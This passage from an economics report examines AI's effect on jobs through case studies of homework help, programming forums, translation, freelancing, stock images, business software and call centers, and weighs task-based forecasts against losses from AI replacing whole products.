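| Homework help | Collapsed | Down about two-thirds in two years at Chegg | Most staff gone | Product replacement |
| Programmers' question sites | – | Down sharply | Few at stake | Product replacement of mostly unpaid work |
| Translation | – | Mixed | Slower growth | Both channels, in unknown proportions |
| Freelance writing and illustration | – | Fewer jobs posted | Lower earnings | Probably product replacement in part |
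| Stock images | Down | Still growing in 2024 | No clear loss | Not shown |
| Business software | Down | Still growing at the start of 2026 | Below trend | Mostly fear so far |
| Call centers | Down at the operator TP | Slightly down at TP | Down worldwide, up in the Philippines | Mostly task automation and offshoring |

### Homework help

Chegg, an American company, sold students subscriptions to step-by-step homework answers, which chatbots now provide for little or nothing. In May 2023, its shares lost almost half their value in a day after the company said ChatGPT was reducing sign-ups, although its revenue fell only about 7% that year.

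The large drop in sales came later. Chegg reported revenue of $78 million in the third quarter of 2025, 42% less than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was down 50.7% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it fell 40% from a year earlier to $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Chegg's third-quarter revenue therefore fell by about 65% in two years.

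Chegg also sells courses in languages and job skills. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue from academic services halved, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from courses fell only 6%. Poor management or a shortage of money would probably have hurt both businesses. But Chegg had deliberately shifted its attention to the courses, and neglect may have sped up the decline in academic services.

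Chegg announced four large rounds of job cuts in 2024 and 2025, affecting 441, 319, 248 and 388 people. Going by the percentages it gave, its staff shrank from about 1,900 to under 500. Freelance experts, many of them in India, wrote most of Chegg's answers, so many of the dismissed employees must have done work that AI hadn't taken over. The freelancers lost work too, but staff counts don't include them.

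These cuts have so far kept Chegg from closing suddenly, as companies can when their sales fall but their fixed costs don't. Its quarterly loss narrowed from $17.5 million to $4.7 million over the year to September 2026.

Students choosing chatbots explains only part of Chegg's decline. Its revenue had already fallen by about 1% in 2022, as pandemic-era remote study ended. Chegg also blames Google, which it sued in 2025, saying that fewer students click through to its site because AI summaries answer their questions at the top of Google's search results. Students who read these summaries instead of visiting Chegg are still replacing its product with an AI product, though they may not have chosen to.

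Other study and writing tools are losing visitors more slowly than Chegg. *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of 9,531 online tools through April 2026. Visits fell 61% at Chegg, 29% at the flashcard site Quizlet, 25% at the paraphrasing tool QuillBot and 15% at the grammar checker Grammarly. Visits are only a rough guide to sales, since many people use Grammarly inside their browser or word processor without opening its website.

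### Programmers' question sites

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to these sites. A general decline in online forums is therefore an unlikely explanation.

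This is product replacement, but it ended few paid jobs because volunteers write the answers. In the employment identity, paid workers per answer were already close to zero, so the site could lose nearly all its questions and few people would lose a wage. The company did cut 28% of its staff in October 2023, but it had roughly doubled its workforce the year before, so some of those jobs might have been cut anyway.

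Reddit, a much larger discussion site, also depends on unpaid contributors. In *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common*, Newton (2026) argues that AI search is sharply reducing Reddit's traffic. The same column reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% in one day in October 2026, erasing around $500 billion in market value, because AI search was also underperforming for Google. An AI product can apparently take visitors from an older site and still disappoint investors in the company that offers it.

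### Translation

AI can automate part of a translator's work, as when a publisher asks the translator to correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. It can also replace the translator's product, as when a traveler who would once have paid for a translated letter translates it on a phone. Employment figures combine the effects of task automation and product replacement.

In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labor markets that adopted Google Translate at different rates. For each additional percentage point that use of the tool rose, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Translator employment still grew over that period, and most of the data predate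 chatbots, so the study is better evidence of slower hiring than of a collapse.

Much machine translation did not replace work by human translators. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5% (Fortune, 2026). Hardly any seller would have hired a translator for a used lamp's listing. Counting machine-translated words would therefore greatly overstate the work that translators lost.

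Demand for spoken interpreting seems to be holding up. Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026) reports that its subsidiary LanguageLine, which provides interpreters by phone and video, billed more minutes in the second quarter. But LanguageLine was also gaining market share, so some of those minutes may have come from rival agencies, and it uses AI to automate parts of the process. Meanwhile, older translation websites lost 22.5% of their visits in the study Rijo describes. Some of chatbots' new users therefore come from earlier software, which had already taken the simplest work from human translators.

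### Freelance writing and illustration

Freelance platforms record each job a client posts, so their data can show a fall in demand within weeks. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared types of work on one large platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and programming jobs had fallen 21% relative to work that AI was less able to do. Postings for image creation fell 17% after image generators came out. Because all these jobs were on the same platform, the end of the pandemic boom in freelancing can't easily explain the difference.

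Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found a smaller effect when they followed individual freelancers on Upwork. Those in occupations exposed to ChatGPT got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, and an excellent record didn't protect them.

The two studies use different platforms, periods and comparison groups, but both results could be right. If postings fall by 21% and 19% of freelancers leave, those who remain have only 2–3% fewer postings each. A study that follows only those who remain can therefore miss much of the loss.

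Neither study can show what the clients did instead. A café owner who generates her own menu illustration has replaced the illustrator's product. An advertising agency whose staff make the picture with AI has automated the illustrator's task, because the agency's customer still buys an advertisement. Small clients are common on these platforms, so product replacement probably accounts for a good part of the decline, but nobody has measured how much.

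### Stock images

Two stock image companies increased their revenue in 2024, two years after image generators became widely available. Revenue rose about 2.5% at Getty Images, to $939 million, and about 7% at Shutterstock, to $935 million. Even so, this kind of business looks equally vulnerable, since a generated picture can often replace a licensed photograph. Shares in both companies fell over 2023 and 2024.

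These sales figures overstate how well the older business is doing, especially at Shutterstock, which bought a competitor, Envato, in 2024 and also sells its images to AI developers as training data. A company can therefore earn money from AI while losing its original customers. Photographers may also be worse off than the totals suggest, because they aren't employees and earn a share of each license. The figures rule out an early collapse, but they are old for such a fast-changing technology and are weak evidence about 2026.

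### Business software

Share prices of business software companies fell in early 2026, as investors worried that customers would replace software subscriptions with AI agents or programs written by AI. The companies' sales had not fallen. ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' help desks, reported in January that its subscription revenue had grown by about a fifth in a year, but its shares dropped about 10% the next day.

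The investors could still be right even though sales are growing, because business customers who have decided to leave may keep paying for some time. Many sign contracts for a year or more, and moving their records to a new system is slow and risky.

Business software companies can also lose sales when no customer switches to another product, because many of them charge per user. Suppose an insurer pays a software company $1,200 a year for each of its 100 claims clerks. If the insurer automates part of their work and keeps 60 clerks, the software company's annual revenue from the insurer falls from $120,000 to $72,000. Forty clerks lose their jobs to task automation, and programmers at the software company may then lose theirs because fewer clerks use its product.

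Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm* reports that employment in software publishing has fallen below its historical trend, as it has in call centers, management consulting and advertising. An industry can be below trend and still be adding jobs. The shortfall in software publishing may not be due to AI products replacing older ones, since software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and now use AI for much of their own programming.

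Salesforce, one of the largest business software companies, cut about 4,000 customer service roles after its own AI agents took over part of the work, though it moved some of those people to other jobs. Salesforce still had its customers and chose to serve them with fewer support staff. It cut almost three times as many roles as Chegg did in four rounds of cuts.

### Call centers

Most people contact a call center to get something else, such as a refund or a working phone line. If the phone company has a chatbot answer them, it has automated the agent's task. But customers who ask their own AI assistant how to restart the router no longer need to call, much as a boiler sensor removes the need for a repair. The phone company may also move the calls to a cheaper country, with or without AI.

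Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide call center employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. Each of the latest eight quarterly readings was lower than a year earlier, which was not true of any of the previous 62, going back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment moved with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office jobs would not explain that divergence, though offshoring and weak demand in particular industries could still have contributed.

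Yet the Philippines, where call centers are a major employer, is still adding jobs. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, while revenue grew 6.9% to $33.9 billion. If staff had grown as fast as revenue, there would have been about 50,000 more workers. Automation could explain that gap, but so could higher prices or a shift toward more specialized services.

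The association's president says the growth counters the notion that AI displaces workers. But the economist J.C. Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that firms can eliminate some positions while adding others, and that they might have hired more without automation. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. He thinks the cut partly corrects an ambitious goal, since reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also make clients postpone expansion.

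The two sets of figures are compatible if work is moving to the Philippines while the total shrinks. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, according to Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Even if every new Philippine job had come from the United States, that would explain less than half of the American loss. Other countries are also gaining work, so offshoring may explain more, but no source tracks individual jobs from one country to another.

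AI may also make offshoring easier, since better translation and communication tools help companies serve customers from abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that the growth of overseas call centers might be a modern version of what happened with eBay's listings. An American agent could then lose her job to a Filipino colleague who uses AI, and this would count as a gain in the Philippine figures.

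Tools that help customer support agents can reduce employment even if people still handle every conversation. In one experiment, agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced improved most. Customers don't call their bank more often when agents work faster, so about 87 agents could resolve the issues that took 100 before (100 ÷ 1.15). If companies adopted such tools widely, employment could fall by more than the 5.3% lost worldwide.

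TP, formerly Teleperformance, is one of the largest call center operators. It reported that revenue fell 1.7% in the first half of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions. Customer care, its largest business, still grew slowly. The decline came from content moderation, in which people check posts for social media companies. Without it, total revenue would have grown 1.7%. If moderation was a tenth of TP's revenue a year earlier, it would have shrunk by about a third. TP attributes the fall to faster automation, which reduced the volume of work, and to tougher competition.

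This is task automation, because the social media companies still have their posts checked but use fewer people to do it. It looks like losing customers to a better product from TP's side because the companies had outsourced the work, so the AI appears in their accounts and the job losses appear in TP's.

Investors reacted much more strongly than TP's customers. In November, TP lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from growth of up to 2% to a fall of 1.5–2.5%, as ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) reports. The shares fell about 16% on the day of the warning, according to ABC Bourse's *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre* (2026).

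People who leave call centers in middle-income countries rarely move up. Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### How many people AI companies employ

Whether AI products create as many jobs as they end depends largely on how much labor they need per dollar of sales compared with older products. Harrison and colleagues found that this ratio, β, was close to 1 for new products at European manufacturers.

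Stock images allow a rough comparison. According to press reports, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had revenue of around $200 million in 2023 and about 40 employees, or $5 million per employee. Getty Images had about 1,700 employees and revenue of about $550,000 per employee. On these numbers, Midjourney has about 0.11 times as many employees per dollar of revenue as Getty (β ≈ 0.11), so it would need roughly nine times Getty's sales to employ as many people.

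The true gap is probably smaller, because Midjourney became famous partly for being so small, and a typical AI startup needs more staff for its revenue. Both companies' headcounts also leave out some of the people behind their products. Getty relies on photographers it doesn't employ, and AI companies rely on data center staff and data labelers. TP reports that its data services for AI developers grew by more than 10% in the first half of 2026, while its content moderation shrank. So some AI products create jobs at companies that are losing other work to automation, though TP doesn't say how many.

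AI companies also aren't simply taking over older firms' revenue. Chegg's annual revenue was $767 million in 2022, and its latest quarter works out to about $186 million a year, a drop of roughly $580 million. Even if all of that money had gone to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it would have been less than 5% of the roughly $13 billion OpenAI took in during 2025. Many students now get their answers free, and much of what OpenAI sells, such as help with programming, had no close predecessor. Getty's and Midjourney's sales grew over the same period, which suggests many of Midjourney's users either hadn't been buying stock photographs or kept buying them.

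This makes the effect on jobs harder to trace. A business may use an AI subscription to automate its own staff's work, replace a freelancer, or do something it would never have paid a person to do, and the AI company records the same sale in each case.

### How large the losses are

Of these occupations, only customer service has lost enough jobs to matter in national statistics. The United States has about 2.6 million customer service representatives, around 1.6% of its roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The 130,180 jobs lost in a year equal about 0.08% of all jobs. There are only about 75,000 interpreters and translators, so the national total would barely change even if half of them lost their work.

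The Bureau of Labor Statistics has named 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that it expects AI to affect. Their employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health care industry, the drop was 1.6%, the Daily Herald reports. Employment of credit authorizers and clerks has fallen 26.2% since May 2022. The Bureau chose these occupations as examples, so they don't measure AI's full effect, and some were shrinking before ChatGPT.

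Goldman Sachs estimates that AI reduces US employment by about 16,000 jobs a month, according to BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month*. That is 192,000 a year, or about 0.12% of payroll jobs. The estimate combines scores for how far AI can displace workers in each occupation and how far it can help them, so it relies on the same kind of task ratings as other exposure studies. The occupations most at risk include telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors, with customer service representatives ranked slightly lower. In all of these jobs, the employer usually decides whether to use AI.

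Employers attributed about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025 to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Such counts can be too high because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to hiring too many people. They can also be too low because an employer that stops hiring makes no announcement, and a tutoring company whose pupils have switched to a chatbot might attribute its job cuts to weak demand.

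Freelancers don't appear in the count of layoffs. The people who wrote Chegg's answers, and the illustrators whose clients now make their own pictures with AI, weren't employees, so no company could lay them off.

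## Whether task-based forecasts understate the speed and shape of job loss

Most forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from task scores. Oks and Romero think this approach misses the larger danger. Their argument depends on three premises: task scores leave out demand for the product, customers can abandon a product faster than employers can reorganize work, and the resulting job losses reach people whose own tasks AI can't do. The evidence is strongest for the third premise and weakest for the second.

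### What a task score leaves out

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list five limits that all exposure scores share. The scores rate the tasks of an existing work process, so they can't describe a process that AI has changed, such as tutoring that no longer needs a schedule. They aren't linked to wages, prices or investment costs. They don't indicate how likely anyone is to adopt the technology. They are opinions from experts or AI models about what AI can do. Researchers also don't agree on whether a high score means that an occupation will disappear, that it will change, or that its workers will need retraining.

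These opinions differ widely. Occupations that score high on Frey and Osborne's 2017 index tend to be badly paid (a correlation with wages of −0.56), whereas those that score high on a later index by Edward Felten and colleagues tend to be well paid (0.54). In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between an index based on patents and one based on AI's test results. Recent indices can agree more closely. Schaal's own, for example, has a correlation of 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Still, a forecast could name the wrong occupations even if no company lost customers.

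The employment identity shows what happens when a forecaster ignores demand. If sales change by a fraction g and the labor in each unit falls by a fraction c, then

jobs left = jobs at the start × (1 + g) × (1 − c)

A forecast that turns task scores directly into job losses assumes that sales don't change (g = 0). If a company has 100 employees and AI cuts the labor needed per unit by 20%, the forecast is that 80 jobs will remain. But if the company loses 10% of its sales to a rival AI product, only 72 remain. If lower prices raise its sales by 10% instead, 88 remain. The forecast therefore understates job losses only when sales fall, and overstates them when sales rise.

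Defenders of exposure scores reply that nobody should read them as job forecasts. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, note that Eloundou and colleagues present exposure as a measure of technical feasibility. That is a fair defense of the scores, but not of converting them into numbers of jobs at risk. Some models, including those of Bessen and of Hampole and colleagues, also account for demand, but they mostly leave out competition from products in other industries.

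Task models are also of little use for predicting how fast jobs will be lost. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the basic version compares the economy before and after a technology arrives, and assumes that people who lose their tasks move smoothly into other work. Any dates in a forecast come from an adoption curve the forecaster added.

### Do customers move faster than employers?

Customers seem likely to switch to AI before employers do. A pupil can try a chatbot in a minute and cancel a lesson the same day. An employer may have to connect AI to old computer systems, rearrange jobs and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Tawil reports that this could take years or even decades.

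Adoption data only partly support this idea. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Among US employers, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is much higher among adults than among employers, but both have been rising by about eight percentage points a year.

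ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, has also grown quickly, from over 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to over 1.2 billion by December, according to the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Its user base grew by about a third in ten months, while the share of US employers using AI grew by about 40% in eleven.

Estimates of how many employers use AI also depend on how researchers count them. The Census Bureau's survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large company. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports from 2026 survey data that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026.

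Other sources give higher figures. Spending data from the payments company Ramp show that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026 (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Brookings describes a similar gap between two earlier surveys, which researchers attributed to one of them including too many large companies. Consumers are clearly ahead of employers in using AI only in the Census figures.

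None of these numbers measures switching. The closest measure is a June 2025 Census Bureau household survey. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that about 57% of adults in the survey said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, but only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person. That is about one in thirteen of those who reported any use, or 12 million people.

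The 4.5% figure may understate product replacement. According to the Atlanta Regional Commission, the survey asked about "a task you would have otherwise hired someone to do", so a student who canceled a Chegg subscription might not have counted it. The survey is also old for such a fast-changing technology. With 7,485 respondents, only about 340 people would have given this answer, which is too few to show which occupations lost the work.

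AI use at work has also had little effect on employment so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. About 55% of American workers have used AI on the job, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Those who had used it in the previous week most commonly said it saved them one to two hours, or 3–5% of a 40-hour week.

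Employers have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, and it grew by 14%, according to a government study described by TechInformed. In late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Forecasters have no similar record of customers' plans to drop a product.

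### What keeps customers from leaving

Customers also face obstacles to switching to AI. Many businesses have contracts with their suppliers, and chatbots cannot do physical work such as unblocking a drain. Lack of trust is another obstacle, though it does not always prevent use. USAFacts reports that only 13.8% of people in households that used AI trusted the information it gave them.

Professional licensing slows the adoption of AI by employers more than by customers. Tawil notes that the rules limit which tasks AI may legally perform in medicine, law and finance, but they don't stop a patient from asking a chatbot what a rash might be. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that Americans already use chatbots to diagnose themselves, and that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Patients still need a professional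 for an operation and for most prescriptions, so doctors might lose some visits and keep others.

Liability can slow or speed AI's replacement of accountants. An accounting firm that relies on AI has to answer to its clients for the mistakes, which may make it cautious. A client who uses AI to do her own accounts doesn't need anyone's permission, but she can't hold an accountant responsible if the tax office fines her. Some clients will pay an accountant to avoid that risk.

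Customers can probably leave fastest when the product is information, a free trial takes minutes and a mistake does little harm. Homework help meets all three conditions, so Chegg's collapse is a poor guide to how quickly law firms or hospitals might lose clients. The historical record also doesn't show that product replacement is consistently faster than automation. Forecasters have good reason to include customer switching for particular products, but not yet to assume that it will generally be faster than automation.

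### Who loses work when a product fails

Suppose a travel guidebook publisher prints and ships its own books and employs 100 people. AI can do half the tasks of its 40 writers and editors and none of the tasks of the other 60. A simple task count would show the equivalent of 20 jobs at risk, all of them among the writers and editors. Now suppose travelers start asking a chatbot for itineraries instead, sales fall by 60%, and the company shrinks evenly.

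| Group | Employees | Task count: jobs at risk | Jobs lost if sales fall 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and editors | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| Printers | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Warehouse workers and drivers | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Cleaners and maintenance workers | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The writers and editors lose only slightly more jobs than forecast from the task count. The main difference is among the other employees, who were forecast to lose no jobs but lose 36.

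The total is three times as high only because the example assumes a large fall in sales. If sales fell by 20%, the company would lose 20 jobs, the same number as in the task count, but 12 of them would still belong to people with no exposure to AI. The number of jobs lost therefore depends on how many customers leave, but people with no exposure to AI lose work even when few do.

The task count also exaggerates the effect of automation. If AI halves the time the exposed tasks take, it saves the equivalent of 10 jobs instead of 20. But a few people whose own tasks aren't exposed can also lose their jobs, since a company with fewer writers needs less office space and fewer cleaners.

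Product replacement may also concentrate job losses in particular companies. Suppose ten such publishers have 100 employees each. Automation might remove six jobs at every publisher, or one publisher might lose 60 jobs because its customers leave while the other nine lose none. National statistics would show 60 lost jobs either way. But if 10% of employees leave each year anyway, publishers that need to cut six jobs can avoid dismissals by not replacing six of the ten people who leave. The publisher that needs to cut 60 jobs would still have to dismiss 50 people.

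If that publisher is the main employer in a small town, the 50 people will compete for the same few openings. Local shops may then lose customers. A task-based forecast for the town could miss this, because most printers and drivers have low exposure scores. Replacing a product whose makers are spread across the country would cause less local damage.

However, workers whose job losses a task count misses may find new work more easily. A driver who loses her job at the publisher can apply to other companies because AI hasn't reduced the need for drivers, while a writer may find that every publisher needs fewer writers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that an occupation can be more exposed than its own score suggests if the jobs its workers would normally move to are also exposed. The large losses of high earners after a rival's innovation suggest that coworkers whose skills suit only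 the failed product would have a harder time than the driver.

### Why forecasts may be too high

Task-based forecasts may overstate job losses, a possibility that critics who focus on lost customers can overlook. AI often can't finish the tasks it speeds up. Tawil notes that even if AI is right 99% of the time, a person may have to check all of its work. If a report takes an hour to write, and AI drafts it in seconds but checking takes 40 minutes, AI saves a third of the time. A rater who overlooked the checking might count the whole hour as saved.

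Cheaper output can also bring in more customers. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. If output stayed the same, a 1.4% rise in productivity would cut employment by about 1.4%, so they expect higher output to save about half of those jobs. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

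These are forecasts of modest change, but executives may struggle to foresee product replacement. Few are likely to say in a survey that their customers will soon leave, and the threat may come from a company they don't consider a competitor.

New products create jobs that a list of today's tasks can't include. In one study that Tawil cites, Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products and reach new markets. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that few studies assess how many jobs AI could create, and they know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. Adding up the losses in AI studies without counting new jobs would overstate the net job loss.

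The new employers may be small, though. Fruits and Stout describe research that found more first-time founders starting businesses after ChatGPT's release, but with smaller founding teams. In an experiment that Tawil describes, startups chosen at random for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If the startups took much of that revenue from older companies, they would be displacing jobs as well as creating them.

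### A larger forecast built from tasks

A forecast can predict large job losses without including product replacement. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron of the trading adviser Liminal Capital combine task scores with estimates of how quickly AI spreads. In an article for the website ProMarket, they forecast that AI will eventually eliminate about 20 million American jobs. They compare this with the 10 to 12 million implied by a Goldman Sachs estimate that 6–7% of jobs will disappear.

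They first estimate the share of each industry's work that AI can complete from start to finish. This ceiling is about 12% in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. They also apply Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. If people still have to do a fifth of a job, the job can go at most five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2), however fast AI does the rest.

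They then estimate how quickly each industry approaches its ceiling, using four rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Innovation | How fast AI becomes able to do a task |
| Deployment | How fast firms give workers the tools |
| Adoption | How fast firms and workers reorganize to benefit from them |
| Displacement | How fast AI goes from helping workers to replacing them |

Verschuere and Cameron find that deployment is well ahead of adoption and that displacement has barely begun. This could explain why AI seems to be everywhere while employment statistics look normal. They calculate that the most exposed industries have 2.9 million fewer jobs than their pre-pandemic trend would imply, mainly because of reduced hiring. But the pandemic changed many of those trends, so AI may not have caused the whole shortfall.

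The 20 million is about an eighth of US payroll jobs. Losing that many would take more than a century at the current pace, which Goldman estimates at 16,000 jobs a month, so the forecast depends on losses speeding up enormously. It also assumes that physical work, regulation and personal relationships will keep the ceilings from rising as AI improves. But regulations can change, and many task scores changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. The Liminal Capital researchers disclose that they and their employer could benefit if AI investments rise in value.

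This large job estimate weakens the claim that task-based methods necessarily produce low numbers. Acemoglu's small productivity estimate also starts from tasks, and the two differ mainly in their assumptions about adoption, savings and the range of work AI can do. But job losses can exceed the share of work that AI can automate. If people's own AI assistants solve their problems, a call center loses whole calls, including the quarter of the work that only a person could have done.

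### Evidence that would separate the channels

Researchers would need to compare several kinds of evidence to tell whether task automation or product replacement is causing job losses, because a weak economy can cause losses that look like those from product replacement.

| Evidence | Task automation | Product replacement | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the old product sold, by all its makers | Steady or rising | Falling | Falling |
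| Labor per unit | Falling | Roughly steady | Steady or rising |
| Coworkers with low exposure | Mostly keep their jobs | Lose jobs too | Lose jobs too |
| Where the losses occur | Mostly at surviving firms | More at firms that close | More at firms that close |
| Former customers' use of an AI alternative | Little change | Rising | Little change |

Sales figures have to cover every maker of the product, since a single company can lose customers to a competitor that automated. Closures are also ambiguous, because the companies that closed may have automated too slowly.

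With data on unit sales and employment for a whole industry, researchers could estimate how much each channel contributed to job losses. Suppose employment falls from 1,000 to 700 while unit sales fall by 20%. Labor per unit must then have fallen by 12.5%, because 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 700. Lost sales account for 175 to 200 of the 300 lost jobs, depending on which change the researchers apply first, and lower labor per unit accounts for the rest. They would still have to check whether customers had switched to AI or just had less money.

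Current surveys aren't designed to detect job loss at companies whose products AI replaces. The Census Bureau has asked businesses how "the use of Artificial Intelligence" affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Most owners probably took the question to mean their own use of AI. A tutoring company that had lost half its pupils to a chatbot could truthfully have answered that its own use of AI had not affected its employment.

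Companies that have closed can't answer the survey. It is otherwise well suited to the task because, as Willison explains, it goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The Bureau could ask whether a business has lost customers to an AI product, then use tax or payroll records to find out which businesses later closed.

Tawil supports a proposal for the Department of Labor to work with AI developers, payroll companies and hiring platforms to publish more detailed data, including how heavily businesses use AI. Those data would help measure task automation. To measure product replacement, the household survey would need many more respondents and a follow-up question about what kind of worker or service each person had replaced with AI.
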